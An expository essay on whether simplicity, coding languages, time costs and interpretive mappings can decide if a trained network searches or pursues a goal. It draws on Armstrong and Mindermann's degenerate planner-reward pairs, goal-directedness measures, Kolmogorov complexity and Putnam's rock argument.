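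The argument assumes that the coding language can express these instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the conversions never add more than c bits. They accept that the result fails in some contrived languages, such as one that encodes the intended pair as the symbol 0 and gives every other pair a very long code.

The sign of the reward causes another problem. They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so

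−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A person who competently pursues a goal R acts exactly like a person who pursues the opposite goal, −R, and is perfectly bad at it. The two descriptions differ by only two minus signs, so their lengths are nearly equal. A machine that chose the wrong one would work for the opposite of what the person wants. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) has much the same ambiguity, because a policy scores as highly for the goal it avoids as for the goal it achieves.

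### Why the sensible description may be longer

So far, the sensible pair's description could still be as short as those of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that for people it is longer.

Their main argument is that a sensible pair has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, seeing the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A description of these people has to give the size of this bias and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains what people pay, but it doesn't mark which part of the price comes from the bias and which from liking chocolate.

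They also argue that no short rule could derive these judgements from the policy, because the judgements vary too much. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The order of the questions can also change what people say about their own values. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule to separate preferences from mistakes, but they haven't found one.

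This argument is weaker for a small trained network than for a person. If a network always takes the shortest route out of a maze, "an optimal planner with a reward at the exit" is a sensible description, and it is short because there are no biases to list. Its length should be close to the minimum, so it would tie with the degenerate pairs. A tie still fails the margin test, so simplicity alone would not choose the goal. The argument is stronger when the network makes mistakes. If the network always avoids one corridor, it may be planning badly, or its reward may include a small penalty for that corridor, and either description could take about the same number of bits.

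One natural response is to count computing time. The greedy planner has to compare all the available actions, and the reward R_π runs the whole policy again to check each one, which is slow. An appendix to the paper therefore considers two measures that add a cost for time. If ℓ(p) and ℓ(R) are the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward, and t is the time it takes to run them together, the measures are

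Kt = ℓ(p) + ℓ(R) + log t,

KT = ℓ(p) + ℓ(R) + t,

each minimised over all programs for p and R. Neither measure removes the indifferent planner, which never looks at its reward and so takes about as long as the policy itself. The greedy planner survives as well if planners can read the reward's program and not just its values. It can then recognise that the program is a wrapper around π, run π once and return the answer. The paper gives only a sketch of this proof, but the trick is easy to follow.

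Armstrong and Mindermann also reject limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward, because every degenerate pair has one part that is trivially short. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long would exclude all three pairs, but someone could get around this by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest. They could then divide the length between planner and reward in any proportion.

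### Which assumptions remove the degenerate pairs?

*Agents and Devices* and MEG avoid these results by allowing only certain planners and rewards. In the grid with balloons, *Agents and Devices* considers only agents that try to reach one of four places, which excludes both a planner that ignores its goal and a reward that copies the policy. MEG also excludes the indifferent planner, because a system can't score above zero for a constant utility function. It excludes the reward that copies the policy only if the utility function can't depend on the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the class of utility functions over actions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a utility function can then copy the policy as the greedy planner's reward does.

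Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. With strong enough assumptions, behaviour does reveal the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by designing environments and testing the agent in them, provided the agent sees its whole environment, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built from large language models (LLMs) meet these conditions.

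The positive and negative results are compatible. The measures show how well a goal predicts behaviour once someone has chosen which planners and goals to consider, and the theorem shows that preferring short descriptions can't replace that choice.

The theorem weakens claims about goals more than claims about search. Suppose the shortest program for a network's policy is a search for the exit of a maze. The indifferent planner p_π can contain that whole program, including the exit's position. The planner then ignores its reward, but the description still includes a procedure that generates routes, compares them and selects one. Only the boundary between planner and reward has changed. The negated pair also keeps the search, since choosing the lowest of the negated scores takes the same comparisons as choosing the highest of the original ones. All these pairs can therefore give the same answer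 to whether the shortest program for the policy contains a search. That answer doesn't show whether the network runs the program, because a network that stores a table can have the same policy.

Critics of the theorem have compared it with physics, where we also divide a description into laws and initial conditions. We could write degenerate "laws" that produce the actual history of the universe whatever the initial conditions are, and the resulting description would be only slightly longer than the shortest one. Yet few people conclude that simplicity can't help us find the laws of physics. The comparison is a good one, but physicists can test the same laws on many different starting conditions in the laboratory. To test a planner in the same way, we would have to give the system a different reward and see what it does, which is possible only if we can find the part of the system that holds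 its reward.

### Looking inside

An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient* gives an example in which knowing an agent's internals helps to identify its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. His confident play suggests that he might. Alice calls, paying to compare hands. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his behaviour that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call, although their reward functions are exact opposites.

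Her algorithm could show whether she is trying to win or lose. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But Armstrong and Mindermann say that this works only if variables with names like "cards" and "chance of winning" really stand for those things. A trained network has no variable names, so whoever interprets it has to supply them.

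*Learning human preferences* describes knowledge of an agent's full policy as black-box knowledge. White-box access reveals the agent's internal parts and how they connect, and structured white-box access adds labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences". The theorem concerns black-box knowledge. Plain white-box access goes beyond that, because it can show whether a network stores a table or compares routes. Finding the goal also requires labels, and sometimes no single part may fit the label. A preference could be something an onlooker calculates from many of the network's numbers, even though the network never calculates it.

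A researcher can test a proposed label by editing the numbers that supposedly hold the reward, as with the stored exit in the maze. If the network plans with them, many moves should change at once. If they were the zero reward of an indifferent planner, no moves would change, and if they were one entry in a reward that copies the policy, only one would. These descriptions all fit the unedited network's behaviour but imply different results after the edit. The test can't distinguish the original planner and reward from the negated pair, because negating both the planner and the new reward gives the same moves.

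In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. Another version of the ratio compares sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, with ordinary random ones. Since these ratios are hard to calculate for a large model, they trained a classifier to estimate one from activations. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, using either a single random token (a word or piece of a word) from each text or all the tokens. The classifier could still tell the two kinds of training apart, with some noise, in models fine-tuned on a different dataset.

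This shows that the kind of training can be detected from the activations. To take this as evidence of goal-directedness, we also have to assume that training on a single token is like training on a sparse reward, and that sparse rewards produce goal-directed systems. The experiment doesn't test either assumption, and the classifier doesn't identify a goal or a search.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

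Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to MEG don't succeed. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, so every strategy is equally good and random wandering looks like an optimal search. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say the definition is too permissive in such cases. But MEG gives every policy a score of zero when all of them have the same expected utility, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Zero seems right, since the mouse's behaviour is then no evidence that it wants anything in particular.

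Their objection about the precision of goals is much stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. These goals predict the same moves in the original grid but different moves elsewhere, and there is no general rule for how finely to divide them. In CliffWorld, for example, the narrower goal scored almost twice as high as the true one. MEG is also harder to compute when there are several agents. If two mice compete for the cheese and each takes account of the other's choice, the causal diagram behind MEG contains a loop, and the methods that can handle such loops quickly require too much computation to be practical.

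Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system will help, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and because a goal may depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse might look for something yellow without representing cheese. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights don't contain the goal. A network's weights determine all its outputs, so if the two tasks require different outputs, the weights must contain the difference in some form. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier may have failed because of its type.

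A MEG score depends on the chosen variables, goals and family of planners, so it means little when reported without them. Observers who agree on those choices will get the same score. Search, by contrast, is a claim about a procedure. The mouse's brain either compares several routes or it doesn't, whether it represents cheese or only yellow things. Showing that it does may still require interpreting its internal states, but uncertainty about what the mouse wants doesn't by itself make it uncertain whether the mouse searches.

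Arghal and colleagues come closest to answering this question directly. They accept that behavioural measures have serious weaknesses, so they combine them with evidence from inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square in text grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The model chose the best move less often when the grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

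They then added a key to some of the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. "It wants to reach the goal square" therefore predicts most of what the model does but doesn't predict its consistent attraction to keys. As with the corridor in the maze, the moves alone don't show whether this is a second goal or a mistake in pursuing the first.

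The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this decoded information. The activations held more of the map and the longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. Researchers can therefore judge the model's moves against what it seems to represent as well as against the true grid, and a wrong move might be a sensible response to an inaccurate map.

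That is a useful answer to the complaint that lack of ability can look like lack of a goal in behavioural tests. It doesn't settle whether the model searches, because a probe can read several future moves from the activations of a system that never compared them with alternatives. The horizontal-then-vertical rule, for example, fixes the whole route in advance without considering another.

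## Does the winner change with the coding language or the computing time allowed?

The maze planner took 800 bits in one assumed coding language, and another language might express it in more bits or fewer. A theorem limits how much this can matter. Solomonoff (1964), Kolmogorov (1965) and Chaitin (1966) found it independently, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). If U and V are two universal languages, each able to express any computable procedure, there is a constant c such that

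|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every object x. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x, so people call this the invariance theorem.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the proof with Lisp and Python. Once someone has written a Lisp interpreter in Python, any Lisp program becomes a Python program if we put the interpreter in front of it. The shortest Python description of x is therefore longer than the shortest Lisp description by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The theorem requires each language to be able to run the other's programs with an interpreter in front of them. The notes mention a universal machine that reads programs only as rows of ones, which makes long programs so much longer that no constant bounds the difference.

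A fixed constant does not matter to a theorist who studies longer and longer strings. It also does not affect Campolo's claim about environments that keep growing, because the table grows without limit and must eventually become longer than the search in every such language. But the constant can matter for a trained network, which is a single finite object. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the constant a fundamental problem for short sequences, since for any given sequence some language makes its complexity minimal.

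The theorem also concerns only the length of the shortest description, whereas we want to know whether that description contains a search. To find out, we can apply the interpreter argument twice. Let S be the length of the shortest description that contains a search and H the length of the shortest one that doesn't. Suppose that translating from U to V adds at most a bits and translating back adds at most b. If a search still counts as a search when an interpreter runs it, then

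H_V − S_V ≥ (H_U − S_U) − (a + b).

So if the search description is shorter by more than a + b bits in one language, it is also shorter in the other, but a smaller advantage may disappear.

### A language with a planner built in

Suppose a second language has a built-in route planner, so the planner takes 300 bits to describe instead of 800. The table's entries take the same number of bits in both languages.

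| Grid | Table (bits) | Search, first language | Search, planner built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 286 | 807 | 307 |
| 13 × 13 | 336 | 807 | 307 |
| 20 × 20 | 798 | 809 | 309 |
| 100 × 100 | 19,998 | 813 | 313 |

In the second language, the search becomes the shorter description at 13 × 13, rather than at 21 × 21 as in the first. For the eight sizes from 13 × 13 to 20 × 20, the winner therefore depends on the language, even though the policy is the same. On the 20 × 20 grid, the table is 11 bits shorter than the search in the first language and 489 bits longer in the second.

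The built-in planner also changes the comparison with heuristics. On the 21 × 21 grid, the horizontal-then-vertical rule is shorter than the search in the first language if it has at most 66 exceptions. In the second language, that limit falls to 18. A policy that follows the rule with 40 exceptions therefore counts as heuristics in the first language and as search in the second.

A determined person can get any result by choosing the coding language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to change an ordinary language so that one very short input makes the machine run a long program of your choice. If that program is the 19,998-bit table, the table takes only a few bits to describe, far fewer than the search. Most people would call this cheating. A language that includes a route planner is harder to dismiss, since a robotics engineer might want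 such a language for ordinary work.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett describes an extreme case, a language in which all behaviours are equally simple. In his formalism, a vocabulary is a set of basic facts, a statement combines some of them, and a behaviour's complexity is the number of facts in the shortest statement that identifies it. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, each behaviour has a single fact of its own, so all have the same complexity. Complexities can differ only if the vocabulary leaves some facts out. Bennett argues that real vocabularies must be finite, because a finite region of space and time can hold only a finite amount of information. Some behaviours can then be simpler than others, but the vocabulary determines which ones.

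### Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length and ignores its running time. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues that this favours search, because a search program only has to state the goal and loop through the candidates. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average to sort 20 items.

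If the best moves depend on a maze's walls in irregular ways, it seems that unlimited computing time lets a short search replace a long list of moves. Vendrov claims more broadly that some form of search is always the shortest program when computing time is unlimited. That is too strong, because "Always do A" is shorter than any search for A, and the horizontal-then-vertical rule is shorter than a search in an open room.

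A network's running time is limited. Vendrov's typical network performs at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. With this budget, search uses computation that could instead run a better policy directly. The budget also limits which programs can describe a trained network. A short program can play perfect chess by following every continuation to the end, but no network with Vendrov's budget can be running that program, however well the network plays.

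Vendrov's budget excludes some searches but not all. Suppose a maze on the 21 × 21 grid has an exit 200 steps away. A search that spreads outwards one cell at a time needs 200 rounds, so it doesn't fit into 50 steps. Another search starts with the distances between neighbouring cells and repeatedly joins pairs of known routes. This doubles the length of route it can handle in each round, so eight rounds are enough for 256 steps. Each round needs 441^3 additions, or about 86 million, and the distances take up about 97 kilobytes if each pair of cells is stored once in one byte. In theory, this search only just fits the budget.

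Vendrov was answering claims about compact search made by John Wentworth and others. In the comments, Wentworth defended the broad sense of search and objected that enumerating candidates is a wildly inefficient way to do it. Vendrov replied that a method that evaluates very few candidates is not very search-like. Another commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics and an efficient search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. The shortest description of a network that combines the two would probably contain both parts, and its length in bits does not set a threshold at which the network counts as searching.

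### Adding a cost for time

Armstrong and Mindermann's measure Kt adapts one by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For an object x, Levin's version is

Kt(x) = min over programs p that output x of [ length(p) + log2 t(p) ],

where t(p) is the number of steps p takes. For a policy, we can let t be the number of steps needed to choose a move from the worst starting cell.

Suppose the exit of the same maze is 200 steps away. One search program tries every sequence of moves, shortest first, until one reaches the exit. This program is simpler than the one that spreads outwards, so assume its code takes 500 bits instead of 800. There are 4^200 = 2^400 sequences of 200 moves, so it may need about 2^400 steps. The program that spreads outwards checks at most four neighbours of each cell, so it needs at most 1,764 checks. The table finds its answer in one step.

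| Description | Length (bits) | log2 of steps | Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence of moves | 509 | 400 | 909 |
| Spread outwards from the cell | 809 | 11 | 820 |
| Table | 880 | 0 | 880 |

The exhaustive search has the shortest description by 300 bits, but under Kt it comes last, behind even the table. The efficient search wins under Kt because making a program a million times slower adds only 20 bits. The penalty is therefore small for efficient searches and large only for impractically slow ones.

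Adding t itself, rather than its logarithm, penalises running time much more heavily. On the 100 × 100 grid, the efficient search may check 40,000 neighbours, so its total is 40,813 and it loses to the table, at 19,999. But if we count all the work on one cell as a single step, the search takes 10,000 steps and wins with 10,813. Under Kt, the same change of unit changes the total by only 2 bits. A measure that penalises time this heavily therefore has to specify a unit of time, because the choice of unit can decide the winner, just as the choice of language can.

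A time limit also makes the shortest program computable in principle, because a researcher can run every candidate, shortest first, and stop each one when its time is up. In practice there are far too many candidates. Without a time limit, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because some candidates run forever and there is no general way to identify them. Finzi and colleagues also discuss a theorem by Chaitin, which says that any formal system has a limit L such that the system can't prove of any particular string that its complexity is above L. They put L at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines. A researcher can show that a network has a short description with search by writing one down, but for a large network there may be no way to prove that heuristics couldn't be shorter.

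Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s, keeps a program's length and running time separate. An object's depth is the running time of the fastest program within a few bits of the shortest. A table of random moves is shallow, since its shortest program just prints it. A table of the best moves in a large irregular maze is deeper, because any short program for it has to run for a long time. Depth is evidence that a long computation produced the table, but not that the network runs that computation when choosing a move.

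### Descriptions for a particular reader

So far, the reader of a description has been a machine. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add the cost of making a description understandable to a person. They start from a network M that someone has divided into parts. D is the diagram of how the parts connect, f stands for each part, and I is the method for translating what the parts do into human terms. The compositional description length is

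L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I), where L_rep(M) = L(D) + Σ L(f).

The representation cost L_rep covers the diagram and the parts, and depends on the model and the code. The interpretation cost L_int depends on the reader, because it measures how far the parts are from concepts the reader already has. Gauderis and colleagues look for the least complex explanation that is faithful to within a tolerance the user chooses, whereas the calculations with exceptions traded length against errors.

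A new decomposition M′ may be shorter but harder to understand. Their parsimony criterion states that it improves the explanation exactly when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′, I) − L_int(M, I).

Suppose describing a network as a search takes 500 fewer bits than describing it as a list of rules. A programmer who knows how tree search works may need no extra explanation, so the search is the better description for her. A reader who needs 2,000 more bits of explanation to understand tree search should prefer the rules. The two readers differ much like the two languages in the maze example, because the programmer's knowledge is like a language with a built-in planner.

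A worked example in the paper uses a small linear network that classifies pictures by animal and colour. The code uses 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each part or connection. Describing the network as a single part takes 2,096 bits. Describing it as three parts, one of which feeds both the animal and the colour classifier, takes 1,824 bits. Disconnecting the colour classifier from the shared part reduces this to 1,744 bits.

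The ranking of the descriptions depends on the coding language. The single-part description has 256 parameters and 3 parts and connections in total, while the 1,744-bit description has 200 parameters and 9 parts and connections. If each parameter took only 1 bit, the descriptions would take 304 and 344 bits, and the single-part one would be shorter. Judged by length alone, a fourth decomposition that the paper doesn't consider is better than the others. Once the colour classifier is disconnected, the shared part feeds only the animal classifier, and because the network is linear, we can multiply the two together. The result takes 1,136 bits under the paper's code and gives the same outputs, but it omits an intermediate step that the network performs.

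Gauderis and colleagues give a condition under which compression is guaranteed to help. The code must be comonotonic with ease of interpretation, meaning that whenever M′ is no longer than M under the code, M′ is also no harder to interpret. Any compression then passes the criterion, because the left-hand side is at least zero and the right-hand side is at most zero. The result is correct, but the condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since checking it requires knowing what the reader finds easy to interpret. They suggest using codes that favour sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structure. They motivate this with a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, but their theorems don't depend on it. They acknowledge that the code in their example isn't comonotonic.

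### What an observer with limited time can learn

People can't run a program for 2^400 steps, and Gauderis and colleagues admit that standard measures of complexity are poor models of human readers for this reason. They point to epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues define for observers with limited computing power. Let X be random data and let P range over the programs that can generate such data, and calculate its probabilities, within a time limit T. Choose the program P* that minimises

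length(P) + E[ log2 1/P(X) ],

where E is the average over X. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term. Epiplexity counts the structure that the observer can use, and the entropy counts what still looks random.

The same maze policy can have a very different epiplexity depending on the observer's computing time and how often it sees the moves. Suppose the observer already has the layout of an irregular 21 × 21 maze and sees the best move in every cell once. If it has time to run the search, P* is the search program and the epiplexity is about 809 bits. If it doesn't, and it knows no useful rules, storing the moves in a table saves nothing compared with treating them as random, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is about 880 bits. If this second observer sees all the moves ten times, treating them as random takes 8,800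 bits, so storing the table is shorter and the epiplexity rises to about 880 bits.

Finzi and colleagues found that the winner changed with computing power in an experiment on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on or off according to their own state and those of their two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict the row after many updates. One version had to predict the final row directly, while the other could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct version gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity at first grew as computing power increased. Above a threshold, the step-by-step version suddenly became better, and both the total length and the epiplexity dropped sharply.

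They suggest that the direct version learned many rules about moving patterns and their collisions, while the step-by-step version learned to apply the automaton's simple rule repeatedly. Applying a rule repeatedly is simulation, not search, but it involves the same trade-off between a short program that needs a lot of time and a longer collection of shortcuts. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the description lengths, not from examining the networks' internals. Finzi and colleagues also consider this kind of reversal uncommon, and they expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data.

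Another of their experiments comes closer to search. A model saw a row of 32 cells with the first h missing and had to predict the row four updates later. The computing power needed for training grew exponentially with h. This would make sense if the model learned to try all 2^h ways of filling the gap and discard those that didn't fit. But the growth rate alone can't show that it did.

Epiplexity is also hard to use as a practical test. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither existing estimation method produces a low-compute signal that engineers could optimise directly during training.

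### Do reasonable languages agree?

Kolmogorov expected description lengths in "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If so, changing the language could reverse the search's 71-bit lead over the table on the 21 × 21 grid, but not its 19,185-bit lead on the 100 × 100 grid. A few hundred bits could matter even for a network with billions of parameters, because the best descriptions with and without search may be close in length. The degenerate planners and rewards, for example, stay within a few bits of the minimum however complicated the policy is.

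"Reasonable" is also difficult to define. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), discusses two attempts. Markus Müller tried to find natural universal machines by considering how likely one machine is to simulate another, but this didn't work. The other attempt is to accept only languages with a short interpreter on some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

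According to the thesis, an idealised predictor that weights programs by their length makes at most K(x) mistakes on a computable sequence x of zeros and ones, so changing the language changes this limit only by a constant. On the 21 × 21 grid, the policy is 880 bits long. The limit is about 809 mistakes in the first language, which guarantees almost nothing, and 309 in the second. On the 100 × 100 grid, the policy is 19,998 bits long and the limit is 813 or 313 mistakes, which is a useful guarantee in either language. The choice of language therefore matters much less for prediction when a policy is long compared with its shortest description.

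Nate Soares proposes a different repair in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*. As in the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices, every program counts and not only the shortest. For a function f,

complexity(f) = −log2 Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p that compute f.

Two 17-bit programs then count as much as one 16-bit program. His motivation is that programs often contain arbitrary choices, such as where to put the origin of a coordinate system. Such a choice shouldn't make the function more complex if every option works equally well.

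For search, this would mean comparing the total weight of all programs that search with that of all programs that don't. Suppose a rule has one program of 101 bits, while search has 1,024 programs of 110 bits each, which differ only in details such as the order in which they store cells. The rule's program is the shortest, but the search programs together weigh as much as one program of 100 bits, so search gets twice the weight of the rule. This seems fairer than comparing only the shortest programs, and it gives a ratio rather than just a winner.

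This measure still depends on the language, because the programs and their lengths do. Commenters pointed out that information theorists already knew the idea, and that for any function the two measures differ by at most a constant that depends on the language. Soares accepted this but answered that a constant of even 10 bits would allow a factor of 1,024. A later commenter added that the difference has no constant limit for predictions about infinite sequences.

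A last reply is that a measure can be relative and still objective. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, whether a search is the shortest description in a given language and within a given time limit has a definite answer, even if nobody can calculate it. This comparison only partly works. The claim "the network is searching" doesn't specify a language. Also, speeds convert exactly between reference points, whereas description lengths convert only to within a constant, which may be larger than the difference in length between the search description and its rival.

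The time limit is less arbitrary, because we can take it from the network. The table network for the 100 × 100 maze has a single layer of hidden units, which leaves no time to compare routes hundreds of steps long. This time limit excludes the search program and correctly leaves the table. But if an engineer added enough idle layers for a search to fit, the search program would again be the shortest description allowed, even though the network would still be looking up its moves in a table.

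## Can simplicity decide which computation a physical system performs?

A search program can produce the same moves as a network that only looks them up in a table. To avoid describing that network as searching, we have to require that the program's steps correspond to states the network goes through. But it is easy to make the states of almost anything correspond to the steps of almost any program. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly using rocks, waterfalls and clocks as examples.

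### A rock that runs every program

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current one. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. He was arguing against the theory that a system has a mind if it runs the right program. If a rock runs every program, it also runs the right one, so the theory implies that rocks have minds.

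Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and call its physical condition in successive minutes s1 to s7. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same condition twice. We then define

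a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7,

b = s2 or s4 or s6.

Suppose a rock passes through seven physical conditions in a row. If we label them alternately A and B, the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA. If we group the same conditions differently, it has gone through ABCABCA, or seven steps of a chess program.

Chalmers replies that an implementation must also support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the rock were in condition a for any reason, it would have to go into b next. Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a condition that belongs to neither list. The labels also match only one run of the automaton, so if it has other states, such as a C that leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

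Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is easy to meet, because every object with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton that takes no inputs. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a long sequence of states, and a dial is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial positions provide separate runs for the states that the actual run missed.

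Some automata don't even need the dial. Suppose a reliable motor moves a wheel with eight positions forward by one position each second. The obvious automaton for this wheel is a counter, which goes from 0 to 7 and starts again. A less obvious one, the scrambler, multiplies its current number by 5, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8.

| Wheel position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
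|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter's state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Scrambler's state | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At position 2, for example, the scrambler's state is 6. Since 5 × 6 + 1 = 31, its next state should be 7, which is the label at position 3. This works from every position, so the wheel, which only turns, passes the counterfactual test as a scrambler.

To implement an automaton with inputs, an object must also keep a record of those inputs. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, notes that a rock with a recording device would implement an automaton that tests whether numbers are prime. The rock only stores the number, and the mapping from physical states to computational states supplies the answer.

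Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have parts, like the symbols on the squares of a tape. Each part must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the transitions must depend on the parts in the right way. Shagrir thinks this solves much of the problem. Rocks may still implement very simple automata, but he considers that harmless, since a property can be objective even if every object has it, as with mass.

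Which physical states may be grouped as one machine state remains an open question. Scheutz (1999) argued in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* that accounts based on matching states cannot overcome Putnam's theorem. According to Shagrir, Scheutz later suggested taking the groups from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. Chalmers has considered requiring the groups to be "natural", but he found no precise way to state the requirement, and in 1996 he doubted that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could serve this purpose.

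### The shortest interpretation

Simplicity might provide that distinction. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, treats a computational interpretation as a pair of functions:

- f translates states of the physical system into states of an abstract machine;
- g translates inputs to the machine into interventions on the physical system.

Each counterfactual about the machine must translate into one that is true of the physical system. Suppose the scrambler accepts an input that sets its state. Then "if someone entered 6, the next state would be 7" translates into "if someone turned the wheel to position 2, it would move to position 3", which is true. Many interpretations pass this test, so Millhouse ranks them by the Kolmogorov complexity of f and g taken together.

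The criterion in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse, 2018) also measures the length of the interpretation relative to K(M), the complexity of the machine M. Without this adjustment, the best interpretation of every object would be a one-state automaton, because "everything counts as that state" takes almost no bits to describe. The result is a matter of degree, and Millhouse considered a threshold for genuine implementation but didn't endorse one.

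To see how the criterion works, suppose the wheel is enlarged to 1,024 positions and the scrambler is replaced with a machine M whose rule takes 3,000 bits to state. Like the scrambler, M visits all its states in one cycle. Suppose also that a circuit of ten switches follows M's rule. For the circuit, f reads the switches as a binary number and g sets them, which might take 100 bits to describe. For the wheel, f must convert each position n into the state M would reach after n steps, so it contains M's whole rule plus perhaps another 200 bits of instructions for running it.

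| Interpretation | f and g (bits) | Machine (bits) | Machine minus f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit as M | 100 | 3,000 | 2,900 |
| Wheel as M | 3,200 | 3,000 | −200 |
| Wheel as counter | 100 | 50 | −50 |

The gerrymandered mapping from the wheel to M loses because it carries the computation itself. A cleverer mapping couldn't avoid this. Let P be a description of how the physical system behaves. Anyone who has P and f can work out M's rule by finding a physical state for each machine state, letting the system take one step and translating the result. So

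K(M | P) ≤ K(f, g) + c,

where c is small. Knowing that a wheel turns is no help in describing M, so f and g must contain nearly all of M's 3,000 bits. In the circuit, the wiring contains them.

The form of the discount matters too. The table subtracts the machine's length from the mapping's. If we divided the mapping's length by the machine's instead, the wheel would score 1.07 as M and 2 as a counter. Since lower is better, the wheel would be a better M than a counter, which is absurd. Subtraction avoids this result but works poorly for very simple machines. A one-state automaton scores about zero for every object, which is slightly better than the counter's score for the wheel. Millhouse later admitted that he had been somewhat vague about what K(M) is.

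### How much computing does the mapping do?

A short mapping can still perform much of the computation. Suppose a paper map shows an irregular 100 × 100 maze and has a pin that someone can move. The machine takes a cell as input and returns the best first move from there. Here g puts the pin in that cell, and f searches the printed map for a route from the pin to the exit. All the counterfactuals hold. Describing f and g might take 900 bits, but describing the machine could take almost 20,000, because its moves depend on the walls. Judged by length alone, the paper map easily qualifies as a route-finder, even though f does all the searching.

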